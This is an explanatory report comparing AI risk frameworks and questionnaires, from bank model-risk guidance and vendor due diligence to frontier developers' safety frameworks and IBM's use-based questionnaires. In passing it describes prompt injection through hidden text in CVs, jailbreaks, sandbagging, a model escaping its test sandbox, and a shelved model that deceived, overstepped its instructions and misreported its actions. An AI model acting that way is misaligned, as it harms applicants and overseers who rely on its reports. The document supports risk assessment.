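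Suppose a small lender's only AI is a spam filter and the writing aids in its office software. No decision depends on these tools, they handle no sensitive data, and the lender has built no models and has no plans to use AI more widely. All six of its answers match the Initial stage, so 21 of the 230 objectives apply, or 9 per cent. Three years later, the lender uses language models in every department, and one of them approves or refuses small loans by itself after reading customers' account records. Its answers now match the Embedded stage, so all 230 objectives apply.

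The reference guide gives five example controls for each objective and four examples of evidence that would show they work. The guide is more than 400 pages long, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. For the objective on laws and contracts, a lender might keep a register of its obligations and show an auditor the dated record of each review. The examples are suggestions, and following them does not guarantee that a regulator will be satisfied. The law firm ZwillGen thinks the emphasis on evidence is right, because in its view AI governance fails most often because a company cannot show what it decided, who decided it and what testing the decision was based on.

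Several objectives concern purchased AI. A firm should ask suppliers where their data came from, what else they will do with the firm's data, and who holds the intellectual property. These are also good questions for the buyer of a foundation model to ask its developer. The firm's inventory should include AI inside products it has bought and tools that staff have adopted without permission.

### A risky use in a low-stage firm

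A firm-wide stage can fail to reflect one risky activity at an otherwise cautious firm. Suppose the small lender, still at the Initial stage, buys a CV-screening tool. Hiring a few clerks is not a critical banking function, only one department uses the tool, and the lender still builds no models of its own. Its answer on data sensitivity would change, and perhaps its answer on outside suppliers, but the other four could stay the same.

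The lender's stage then depends on how it settles mixed answers. If it uses the most common answer, it remains at Initial and doesn't have to address 209 of the objectives, even though the tool may be rejecting qualified people. If it uses the highest answer, it may have to address a large part of the catalogue because of one tool. The stage measures how heavily the firm relies on AI, but the danger to an applicant depends on how the tool handles their CV.

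KPMG states that the framework is not a risk assessment and that it supplements a firm's existing risk management, so the lender should assess the CV tool separately anyway. The stages are also useful because a credit union with 40 employees cannot work through 230 objectives, most of which would be irrelevant to it. But a busy firm could easily treat a low stage as a finding that its AI is safe. The firm also chooses its own answers, and it has an incentive to choose ones that lead to a lower stage because that means less work.

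The OCC's approach would identify the risk of the CV tool more reliably. It would take into account that the consequence for the applicant is serious and the decision is hard to reverse, however little AI the lender used elsewhere. A firm could sensibly use both methods. The adoption stage would determine its permanent arrangements, such as policies, training and an inventory, and a separate assessment would determine the controls on each use.

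### Controls divided by role

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, arranges its AI Controls Matrix by role in the supply chain. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers companies that develop, train and distribute foundation or fine-tuned models. It gives auditors steps to follow for each control.

The audit steps demand much more than a typical vendor form. To check the control on secure development, for example, an auditor obtains a list of all the models the company developed or changed during the period and compares it with training logs to see whether any are missing. The auditor then picks a sample and looks for records showing that each model in it went through adversarial testing, a privacy evaluation and a bias assessment before release. A company that had tested only its flagship model could truthfully answer "yes" to "Do you test your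 models for bias?", but it would have trouble passing this audit.

Another control requires an independent audit every year, in which the auditor collects the developer's certificates and confirms that they cover the places where the developer trains and runs its models. This goes further than Franki Hackett's client did in accepting a supplier's certificate without checking it, but the audit still doesn't check the client's own set-up.

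The Alliance also has a vendor questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, which turns the matrix's controls into questions that suppliers answer about themselves. Dividing the work by role means fewer people have to guess. For example, an applicant might hide instructions to the model in a CV. The developer can say how well the model resists such instructions, the integrator knows whether its product strips hidden text before the model reads it, and the employer knows whether a recruiter looks at the CV afterwards. If the integrator were asked only "Is your product secure against manipulation?", it would probably give one vague answer covering all three.

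The developer and the integrator can still each leave a risk to the other. The developer may assume that the integrator filters the input, while the integrator assumes that the model needs no filter. Both can describe their own controls accurately, yet hidden text in a CV still gets through. The employer therefore has to read their answers together, or test the finished product with a few doctored CVs. Most buyers also can't inspect a developer's training logs themselves. For them, the audit steps are mainly useful for judging an auditor's report, by checking whether the auditor drew a sample or just accepted the company's policies.

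### Two questionnaires from lawyers

Law firms have to protect their clients' secrets, and many buy software without a large technical staff. The *Legal IT AI Due Diligence Questionnaire* (2024) from Litig, a British group of legal technology specialists, fits on a few pages. It has 41 questions, most of which the supplier answers in its own words, and nine more on the EU's AI Act. If the answer to any of those nine is "yes" and the firm will use the product or its output in the EU, the firm should take legal advice.

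The form is direct, and some of its questions are better than those in much longer documents. One is "What limitations does your AI have? Please try to be specific." Others cover whether the supplier mixes one client's data with another's, and whether the firm can delay a model update during a project. A lawyer halfway through reviewing 20,000 documents with a model has good reason to want the same version for the rest.

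Litig's form includes questions on all five topics the employer raised about its CV-screening tool: bias, the mixing of clients' data, manipulation through prompts, accuracy, and whether the system can explain its output. But it doesn't require any test results, so a supplier could answer "How do you ensure the quality and accuracy of outputs generated by the AI?" with a paragraph about its commitment to quality, and a busy partner might accept it. Free-text answers let an honest supplier mention something nobody thought to ask about, but they also make suppliers' replies hard to compare. The form also has no place for the firm to describe how it plans to use the product, so the supplier has to guess which limitations matter.

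Vague answers about liability could be expensive. Litig includes a question about the supplier's liability and insurance for inaccurate content. According to the American Banker article, vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, and since January 2026 insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Under such a cap, a firm paying £30,000 a year could recover no more than £30,000.

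The Association of Corporate Counsel's *Vendor Due Diligence Questionnaire*, a template for in-house lawyers, first has the employee responsible for the AI system answer yes-or-no questions that rate its use as minimal, limited, high or unacceptable risk. The rating determines which contract terms apply, or whether the company may buy the product at all. Unless the use is unacceptable, the employee and the vendor go on to 29 questions about the vendor. Many concern ownership of data and output. Others cover known and suspected limitations, independent validation, the customer's right to audit, and whether a person reviews recommendations that affect someone's job, health or safety.

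The order of the rating questions can produce the wrong rating, as the CV-screening tool shows. An early question is whether the vendor will train its AI on the customer's data. If the answer is yes, the use is rated limited risk and the employee skips the remaining rating questions. If the answer is no, the employee reaches a question about personal data. CVs contain personal data, so the tool is rated high risk, and the employee never reaches the next question, which would rate the tool unacceptable because it affects access to employment. The tool therefore gets a lower rating if its vendor also trains on applicants' CVs. Putting the most serious question first would fix this. With the current template, the company relies on its legal risk committee, which reviews each use, to notice the mistake.

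### Harm to people outside the contract

Buyers mostly write these documents to protect themselves. The question about illegal or discriminatory output in Litig's form is about how the supplier will keep the buyer "immune from the effects". SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, whereas SR 11-7 also included damage to a bank's reputation. A tool can also harm people who have signed no contract, such as a job applicant whom it wrongly rejects and who may never learn that it exists.

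The OECD's voluntary guidance on due diligence for responsible AI is concerned with people like that applicant. For a bank buying the CV-screening tool, its six steps might look like this:

1. *Build responsible conduct into policies and management.* The bank decides that it won't buy a hiring tool without examining the effect on applicants, and gives a named manager the power to stop the purchase.
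2. *Identify and assess harms.* It works out who could lose a fair chance of a job, consults people who represent them, and asks the integrator and developer what they have tested.
3. *Prevent or reduce the harms.* If the tool marks down people writing in a second language, the bank has the integrator correct it or keeps recruiters reading those CVs themselves.
4. *Track the results.* The bank compares rejection rates between groups and has recruiters reread a sample of rejected CVs.
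5. *Communicate.* It tells applicants that it uses the tool and reports what it has found and changed.
6. *Help to put harm right.* It finds the people the tool wrongly rejected and reconsiders them.

The sixth step goes well beyond the lawyers' questionnaires. Litig's form includes a question about how the supplier would correct unlawful output, but it doesn't require anyone to look for the people affected by that output.

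A company's obligations to people harmed by a model depend on its part in the harm. The OECD's general guidelines for multinational companies distinguish between harm that a company causes, harm it contributes to, and harm linked to it only through a business relationship. A bank that turns people away because of a faulty score has at least contributed to the harm and should help to remedy it. The developer of the underlying model may be linked only through its customers. If so, it should use its influence over them to prevent the harm from recurring.

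A small bank that finds a fault in a large developer's model can complain, but it may be one of a million customers and have little influence. However, it has the applications, the scores and the final decisions, so it can do much of the tracking without the developer's cooperation and stop using the tool if the results are bad.

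## Risk frameworks organised by model capability

Frameworks organised by capability start from what a model can do, whatever its users intend. This covers risks that an organisation would miss by assessing only its own use. A bank can stop using a hiring tool that treats applicants badly, but its assessment would not reveal that a stranger could use the same model to plan a cyberattack. The bank could not stop the stranger, who would not take part in an assessment either. Capability frameworks are mostly for developers, who can test a model and add safeguards before anyone else gets access to it.

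### How a developer's safety framework works

A developer's safety framework connects a list of severe risks to capability thresholds, tests, safeguards and a decision about whether to release the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines twelve of these frameworks in detail, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI first chooses which risks to track. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, *net new* (not already possible without the model), and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Cyberattacks qualify, as does *AI self-improvement*, where a model speeds up the development of its successors.

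OpenAI sets capability thresholds called High and Critical. One of its thresholds for self-improvement is unusually exact. A model reaches it if it produces a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks instead of 20), and sustains that pace for several months. Most companies use vaguer phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (significant help to an attacker) without saying how much help is meaningful.

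Next, the developer tests the model against the thresholds. Testers have to draw out the model's full abilities, because a model that fails with a simple prompt may succeed with better tools or more attempts. A model might also hide its abilities during a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Meta acknowledges in its framework that deception could make test results less reliable.

A model that crosses a threshold needs matching safeguards. OpenAI's framework has three aims for safeguards against misuse: the model should resist *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round its refusals), the company should detect harmful activity, and it should be able to limit access to vetted users only. The framework describes protection against theft in detail for models at the High threshold, but not for those at Critical. None of the twelve companies sets a measurable target for its safeguards against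 misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent.

Finally, the company decides whether to go ahead. OpenAI commits to halting further development at the Critical threshold if its safeguards are insufficient, but doesn't address withdrawing a model that customers already use. OpenAI and Anthropic also allow themselves to judge their safeguards by what competitors do. Anthropic reasons that its own model adds little risk if another developer already has a model with the same dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. This makes sense for a single company, since holding back alone may protect nobody, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

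### Risks before release

A risk check just before release can come too late. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The same day, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had already escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment where developers run tests.

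OpenAI has since argued for checks during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally this documentation would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration for now. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out different protections for each stage. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes. When its own staff use them, it monitors them closely and tests their *alignment*, meaning how far they do what people intend. After release, it guards against misuse and misalignment.

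### Scoring twelve frameworks

In a study at SaferAI, a research organisation, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six other companies had made the same promise but had not published a framework.

The benchmark consists of 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist and a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". One criterion is whether a company describes the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta scored 75 per cent for naming the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

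The criteria have different weights within each of the four dimensions, but the dimensions count equally towards the total. Anthropic's scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent therefore average 34 per cent.

| Dimension | Median | Highest company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
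| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

OpenAI came just behind Anthropic overall, with 33 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8 per cent. The right-hand column combines the best scores any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied the best of its competitors' practices could therefore score three times the median.

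Governance is the area where AI companies have the most to learn from other industries. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer's role in any detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Banks, by contrast, have years of experience arranging independent challenges to their credit models, which SR 11-7 required.

Other gaps are harder to close. No company scored above 10 per cent on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and none expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm but doesn't specify whether it would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of it each year or only a one-in-a-million chance. Safeguards were weakest against *loss of control*, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. The median score for measures to show that a model is safe in this respect was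 6 per cent.

The low totals partly reflect the benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. Nuclear engineers had decades to develop their methods, and nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability that a language model will help someone build a weapon. The study's criticism of vague promises is more persuasive, because companies can replace "may" with "will" in their commitments without any new science.

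The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They took each framework at face value, so a careful company that publishes little could score below a careless one that writes well. The missing card for Grok 4, for instance, went against a commitment in xAI's framework to share evaluation results. The criteria also reward a company for having a threshold, even one too high to catch anything. Scoring involves judgement, although several researchers reviewed the scores and published their reasons for all 780. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

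Other scorings rank the companies differently. This study gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas the website AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch also counts safety research and other evidence from outside the frameworks. None of these tables shows a buyer whose model is safest. The Anthropic score is for a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

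### Legal duties in Europe and California

These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but the law now refers to them. The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is for developers whose models pose systemic risk. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

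The California penalty could help to make companies keep their promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. Anyone can check whether a developer has broken a commitment to keep jailbreaks below 1 per cent, but a statement that it "may consider" further safeguards is almost impossible to break. It is still unclear what would count as a violation.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

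On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October, and its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

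The decision is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, even shortly before a planned launch. It is weaker evidence about capability thresholds, because these measure what a model can do and the reported faults were in how the model behaved. Stelling and colleagues had found companies' plans weakest on this kind of risk, so the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra belong to one of the least developed parts of these frameworks. Without the scores and the pass mark, outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell, or whether OpenAI will hold the next one to the same standard.

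An AI agent that goes beyond its instructions or misreports its actions would cause problems even in an ordinary office. If a recruiter asked it to rank 400 CVs, it might also email rejections to the bottom 300, or claim to have read every CV after skipping 50. A buyer could reasonably ask any developer for its results on tests for these faults, even if the buyer has no interest in cyberattacks or biological weapons.

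### Partnership on AI's tiers

Release type matters as well as capability, because a developer that lets people download a model gives up most of its control over it. Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* takes both into account. The organisation, which brings together companies, civil society groups and academics, wrote the guidance for developers to follow voluntarily. A developer picks one of three capability tiers:

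- *Specialized narrow purpose*: the model does a well-defined task and has little potential for harm elsewhere. A music generator is the example.
- *Advanced narrow and general purpose*: the model works in many contexts or can produce convincing text, images, audio or video. Chatbots, code generators and voice imitators belong here.
- *Paradigm-shifting or frontier*: the model is significantly more capable than existing ones, uses far more computing power, shows signs of teaching itself, or can act directly in the real world.

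The developer then chooses one of four release types: open for download, available only through a controlled service, still in closed development, or released for research. Each of the 12 combinations of tier and release type has its own list of practices. A model that falls between two tiers goes into the higher one. If a later update greatly expands what the model can do, for example by connecting it to live databases, the developer should go through the guidance again.

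The tiers are outdated. The middle tier's examples include GPT-4 and Bard, Google's former chatbot. The ability to execute commands through a released product is enough to suggest that a model belongs in the top tier. Coding agents now do this routinely, so the top tier includes ordinary business software as well as the most advanced models.

The practices themselves have lasted better. Each list separates *baseline* practices, the suggested minimum, from *recommended* ones that go further. For a specialised model that anyone can download, the baseline includes publishing test methods, results, limitations and gaps. Giving integrators details of suggested uses and known limitations is only recommended here. Monitoring the model after release is also only recommended, since the developer can't shut down systems that others have built with a downloaded copy.

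The guidance covers the model and its basic interface. Partnership on AI notes that anyone who builds an application with the model still needs to evaluate that specific use. Under the tiers, a developer selling access to a chatbot model would follow the same practices whether its customers summarised film reviews or screened job applicants.

### The Berkeley profile

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, expanded NIST's four functions into specific practices for developers of the most advanced models. Version 1.1 of their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, dated January 2025, has many more practices than a company could adopt at once, so it marks some as the minimum. Under the profile, developers should set limits on the risk they will accept, identify foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, and have testers attack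 the model to find dangerous capabilities. They should also track important risks they can't yet measure. All of this should inform "go/no-go" decisions at each major stage of development or investment, well before release.

One of its minimum steps helps determine who in the supply chain should take responsibility for a risk. An organisation should do so if it has enough information and ability to act on the risk, or substantially more than the others involved. For a CV-screening tool, the developer would look for bias in the training data, and the employer would compare rejection rates between groups. The rule is less helpful for instructions hidden in a CV, because both the developer and the integrator can guard against them. Read strictly, it makes both responsible, so neither could leave the problem to the other.

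The profile also covers *correlated* failures, where many systems go wrong in the same way because they share a model. Suppose 500 employers use screening tools built on one model, and that model undervalues qualifications from a particular country. An applicant from that country could lose a fair chance at all 500 jobs, but each employer would see only one rejected CV, so none would find the problem by assessing its own use. The developer is much better placed to find it, which is a strong argument for examining the model separately from any one application.

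### What a buyer can use

A developer's safety framework can help a buyer plan for interruptions, such as a delayed release or access limited to vetted users. A security company that wants to use a model to look for software flaws should find out early whether it will qualify for access. An integrator that had planned a product around GPT-6.1 Astra would have needed another model at short notice. A developer might also withdraw a model after release. OpenAI's framework doesn't address this, and Anthropic's 2025 policy treated it as a last resort, so a buyer should put a notice period in the contract.

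A buyer can also judge from the wording how much to rely on the developer's promises. A customer can hold a company to the statement "We will halt development if these safeguards fail". In its framework, xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if xAI itself judges the risks to be "material and unjustifiable".

Buyers can learn almost nothing about everyday errors from these frameworks, and OpenAI's five conditions illustrate why. Suppose a CV-screening tool marks down people who write in a second language. The risk is plausible and measurable, but it isn't clearly net new, because employers discriminated long before language models existed. The harm may not be irremediable either, since a company can often reconsider a rejected applicant. It also falls far below OpenAI's definition of severe. If each wrongly rejected applicant lost $10,000, there would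 have to be ten million of them for total losses to reach even $100 billion.

This is a defensible way for a developer to set priorities, since it can't investigate every use of its model. But a model can stay below every threshold and still invent a termination clause in a contract or a qualification in a CV. Cohere's framework is a partial exception, because it rates the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high. It scored lowest of the twelve frameworks, but the scoring criteria mainly concerned catastrophic risks. A law firm choosing a model to summarise contracts might reasonably care more about Cohere's harm ratings than about the framework's total score.

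## Questionnaires organised by intended use

A law firm and a tourist attraction can use the same model and face different risks. Questionnaires organised by intended use are meant to identify those differences. Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM Research designed one in June 2025 to help project teams decide which entries in a risk taxonomy apply to their projects.

### The six entities of usage governance

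For usage governance, Piorkowski and colleagues divide an AI project into six "entities", each of which can bring its own risks. They call a field of use a "use case" and an intended use a "use".

| Entity | What it is | Example of a risk it can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | The field of use, such as hiring and promotion | Breaking a law on that field, such as New York City's rule that automated hiring tools need a bias audit |
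| Use | The specific problem, such as analysing videos of job interviews | Marking applicants down for an accent |
| Context | Who uses the model, where it runs and where its output goes | Attacks by outsiders, which matter less for a well-controlled internal tool |
| Data | The material that trained or fine-tuned the model | Copyrighted passages reappearing in the output |
| Model | The foundation model itself | Invented facts or toxic language |
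| Prompt | The instructions and other input that the model receives | Misuse, if some of the input comes from end users |

Training data and fine-tuning data need different checks. A buyer can usually assess training data only by looking for signs of problems in the model's output, but can often examine fine-tuning data directly. The prompt often combines standing instructions, the user's message and earlier conversation, and an attacker may control only some of it.

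### Four design requirements

The design has to meet four requirements. The first, *entity risks*, is that an organisation considers the risks of all six entities, because checking only the model would miss risks from the prompt or the context.

The second is that *use contextualises risk*, meaning the intended use determines which risks matter. Piorkowski and colleagues don't think software can judge this reliably in the near term. They expect people to do it, perhaps with help from evaluation tools, so a questionnaire has to give those people enough background about the project as well as a list of possible risks.

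*Risk mapping*, the third, links each risk to the entities that contribute to it and to the stage when someone can assess it. Knowledge about an AI system is spread across many people, who join and leave the project at different times. The data scientists who fine-tuned a model may not be the ones who evaluate it six months later, so it makes sense to question them while they are still involved. Some risks are visible before the team has chosen a model, such as the privacy risk when users will have to type in personal information.

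The fourth requirement is *usability*. The people answering may know little about AI risks, so they need explanations alongside the questions. For the same reason, the questions are meant to find only *potential risks*, which seem likely from the available information but still need review.

Some risks, such as effects on jobs, communities and the environment, don't belong to any of the six entities. Piorkowski and colleagues leave these out and describe their approach as one part of a more comprehensive assessment. Even a finished version might therefore not prompt a company to consider whether its new chatbot will put seasonal staff out of work.

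### From five risks to three questionnaires

Piorkowski and colleagues began with IBM's AI Risk Atlas, whose grouping of risks by origin suited their design. They picked five entries to cover a range of categories and entities:

- hallucination
- toxic output
- *prompt injection*, an attack that manipulates a model through instructions in its input
- restrictions on how customers may use the model
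- personal information in data

Next, the team looked for existing benchmarks. An organisation choosing a model could assess a risk if there were a test for it that ran on finished models. Several of the five risks had no benchmark, so the team turned to a panel of five AI risk researchers, each with five to nine years' experience. One of the five was also an author of the paper.

The panel decided at which stages each risk could be assessed and under what conditions it should count as a potential risk. It produced fourteen conditions, between one and five for each risk. Hallucination had five. One was that the training data contained falsehoods that nobody had removed. Another was that the model's input would include content created by people, which might contain instructions that make the model produce falsehoods.

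The team then turned each condition into one or more questions. The condition about content created by people became two questions: whether the input will include such content, and whether the project will use a generative model. If both answers are yes, the condition is met and hallucination becomes a potential risk.

The panel's answers placed the five risks at three stages, so the team wrote three questionnaires. The *Use Questionnaire* is for whoever defines the project, such as a product owner with no background in data science. A data scientist completes the *Model Onboarding Questionnaire* when the organisation acquires a model, and the *Use and Model Questionnaire* once the organisation has matched a model to a use. A version covering more risks might need further questionnaires for later stages, such as monitoring.

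This method lets a reviewer who doubts a warning trace it back through the question to the condition behind it, and dispute that condition. This is harder with a question bank compiled from older frameworks, where the original reason for a question may be lost. But the conditions depend on the judgement of five people, and another panel might have chosen different ones.

The paper gives an illustration but no user trial, and it provides no evidence that project owners understand the questions or that the questionnaires identify the right risks.

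A small Dutch pilot of a different form gives some support to dividing questions between people. Tacoma, Mulder and colleagues (2024), in *A Thought-provoking Question Matrix to Guide the Development of Foundation-Model-based Applications*, put all their questions about a project into a single matrix and used it for one-hour interviews with developers at three media organisations. The developers could readily explain the intended use, the data and the choice of model, but were less clear about how to measure performance, what was out of scope and who would maintain the application. However, some of these gaps led the developers to topics their teams had not yet discussed. People may lose that benefit if they receive only the questions they can already answer.

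### The visitor-centre chatbot

Piorkowski and colleagues publish the 13 questions for three of the five risks to show how the design works. Their example is a company that wants a chatbot to answer questions at a tourist attraction's visitor centre. They describe the project only briefly, so most of the answers in this table are invented.

| Question, in brief | Possible answer | What it is for |
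|---|---|---|
| A1. What problem are you solving? | Visitors queue to ask about tickets and opening times | Background |
| A2. Who will use the output? | Visitors, including children | Background |
| A3. Who else could the output affect? | Staff, and nearby cafés that it recommends or leaves out | Background |
| A4. What is the model's role in any larger system? | It writes replies using prices from a database | Background |
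| A5. What types of data will go in? | Visitors' questions and the centre's leaflets | Background |
| A6. Will the input include content from people? | Yes | Prompt injection |
| A7. Could the users include malicious outsiders? | Yes | Prompt injection |
| A8. Could those outsiders send input and see the output? | Yes | Prompt injection |
| B1. Did anyone screen the training data for hateful, abusive or aggressive content? | Not found in the documentation | Toxic output |
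| B2. Did the training data contain any? | Not found in the documentation | Toxic output |
| B3. Did anyone remove it? | Not found in the documentation | Toxic output |
| B4. How did they remove it, or where is the evidence? | Not found in the documentation | Background |
| C1. Do the model's terms permit this use? | No, they allow only non-commercial use | Licence limits |

The project owner answers A1 to A8 without outside documents. The yes answers to A6, A7 and A8 make prompt injection a potential risk, since a visitor could try to make the chatbot insult other guests or promise free tickets. The reviewers then use the background answers to judge how serious that risk is. A chatbot that can only quote prices is less worrying than one that can issue refunds, and the answer to A4 should show which kind the company is planning.

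After the company selects a model, a data scientist searches the developer's documents and public test results for the answers to B1 to B4, but in this example finds none. Piorkowski and colleagues would treat toxic output as a potential risk because there is no evidence against it, though they let each organisation set that rule according to its tolerance for risk. If the developer had found and removed abusive text, this condition would no longer apply.

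The paper is inconsistent about B3. In one passage, the answer to B3 helps determine whether toxic output is a potential risk, and in another it only gives reviewers background. The first reading makes more sense because, under the second, a developer that had removed abusive text would get the same warning as one that had left it in.

Companies disclose so little about training data that many models could get this warning, and it would then be little help in choosing between them. A test of how often each model produces abusive replies would be more useful. The data scientist is supposed to look for such tests, but none of the four questions has a place to record a score.

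The last question, C1, requires knowledge of both the model and the use, because whether the licence lets the company use the model depends on whether the visitor centre is a commercial business. In the example the answer to C1 is no, so licence limits become a potential risk, and the company might look for another model. If it did, it could keep its answers to A1 to A8 and would have only five more questions to answer.

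If the same 13 questions were in a single list, one recipient would have to answer them all. The developer couldn't answer A7 or A8 because it doesn't know where the company will deploy the chatbot, and the project owner would probably guess at B1.

Even so, the three questions on prompt injection could miss an attack on a CV-screening tool in which an applicant hides instructions to the model in a CV. The answer to A6 is yes, because applicants write the CVs. But the questionnaire defines users as the people who use the model's output, who here are the employer's own recruiters, so the employer could honestly answer no to A7. The answer to A8 would also be no, because applicants never see the output.

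The panel's condition was broader than the questions the team wrote from it. It said that a malicious user who can prompt the model may manipulate its output, and it didn't require the attacker to see the result. The hallucination condition about content created by people would catch the doctored CV, but the published example leaves out hallucination.

### How much work reuse saves

An organisation with many projects also saves work by reusing its answers about each model. Piorkowski and colleagues don't estimate the saving, but the 13 questions allow a rough calculation.

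Suppose a company has 25 intended uses and four models, and considers every model for every use. That makes 100 pairings.

| Questions about | All 13 questions for every pairing | Three separate questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| The use (8) | 100 × 8 = 800 | 25 × 8 = 200 |
| The model (4) | 100 × 4 = 400 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| The pairing (1) | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 1 = 100 |
| Total answers | 1,300 | 316 |

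The separate questionnaires need 76 per cent fewer answers. The reduction is largest for questions about the model, which are also the ones a data scientist has to search through documents to answer.

The calculation assumes that answers about a model stay valid across uses. This is reasonable for B1, because a customer's use of the model doesn't change whether the developer screened the training data. The assumption is less safe if the company fine-tunes the model for one use or the developer releases a new version. The company should then treat the result as a fifth model. Assessing it for all 25 uses would take 29 more answers (4 + 25), compared with 325 if the company repeated every question. Answers about a use hold only while its context stays the same. If the company moves an internal chatbot to its public website, it has to answer A1 to A8 again.

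The saving also depends on the number of pairings. If the company considered only one model for each use, there would be 25 pairings, and the total would fall from 325 answers to 241, a saving of only 26 per cent.

The saving also shrinks if more questions concern pairings, because nobody can reuse those answers. With ten such questions rather than one, the company would need 1,216 answers instead of 2,200, a saving of 45 per cent. This may be closer to practice, since IBM's commercial software treats more risks as depending on both the model and the use.

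### IBM's commercial version

The software is called watsonx.governance. *IBM enhances the capabilities of watsonx.governance*, by Cassagnol and Hind, describes three questionnaires divided in the same way as those in the research paper, which Hind co-wrote. The questionnaire on the use covers risks such as prompt injection and the exposure of personal information. The one on the model covers biased data and uncertainty about where the data came from, and the one on the combination of the two covers licence restrictions, hallucination and unexplainable output.

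IBM's *Solution components in Governance console* describes three questionnaires for different stages of a company's work. Staff complete the model questionnaire when they bring in a foundation model, the use questionnaire when they review a proposed project, and the combined questionnaire while they develop and document the project. IBM has replaced an earlier, more general risk questionnaire with the use questionnaire. Its decision to sell the three-part design suggests that companies can fit it into their routines, but doesn't show that it finds more risks than a single form.

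Daly and colleagues built an earlier IBM prototype in 2024 to reduce the work of answering the questionnaire. The user describes the intended use in a few sentences, and a language model drafts the answers. Their example is a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms and offers advice. After the user checks the draft, the software suggests suitable models, so the company identifies risks before it commits to a model.

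Using a language model to draft answers helps most when the facts are already in the system's description. The medical chatbot's description mentions patients and healthcare providers, but not whether strangers could reach the system. The model would have to guess the answer to question A7, and a busy user might accept the guess.

### Microsoft's impact assessment template

IBM's questionnaires have only one question about the people a system affects without their using it. In the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template*, Microsoft (2022) gives them much more space. The team building a system describes it once and lists its intended uses. For each use, the team then answers the same eight questions:

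- Does the system solve the problem?
- Whom does it affect, and what are the benefits and harms for each of them?
- Who oversees the system, and who makes decisions with it?
- Which demographic groups might it treat unfairly?
- How well proven is the technology for this use?
- How complex is the task?
- What part do people play in checking the output?
- How unpredictable is the setting?

The team answers most of the other questions once for the whole system, including those on known limitations, misuse and data. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

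In this template, an intended use describes who will use the system, for what purpose and where. In an accompanying guide, Microsoft (2022) advises teams to group similar people doing similar tasks in similar settings, but to separate different purposes because they are likely to cause different harms. For example, a facial recognition system might open an office door or greet guests in a hotel lobby. A false match could let an intruder into the office, but in the lobby it might only mean that a guest hears the wrong name.

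The guide's main example is a system that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. Staff use the predictions to allocate beds, and administrators use them to schedule nurses' shifts. Suppose the system predicts three days for a patient who needs five. In bed allocation, this error may force the patient to leave before recovering, while in scheduling it may leave the ward with too few nurses on the last two days, which affects every patient there. A single assessment covering both uses might record only that the predictions can be wrong.

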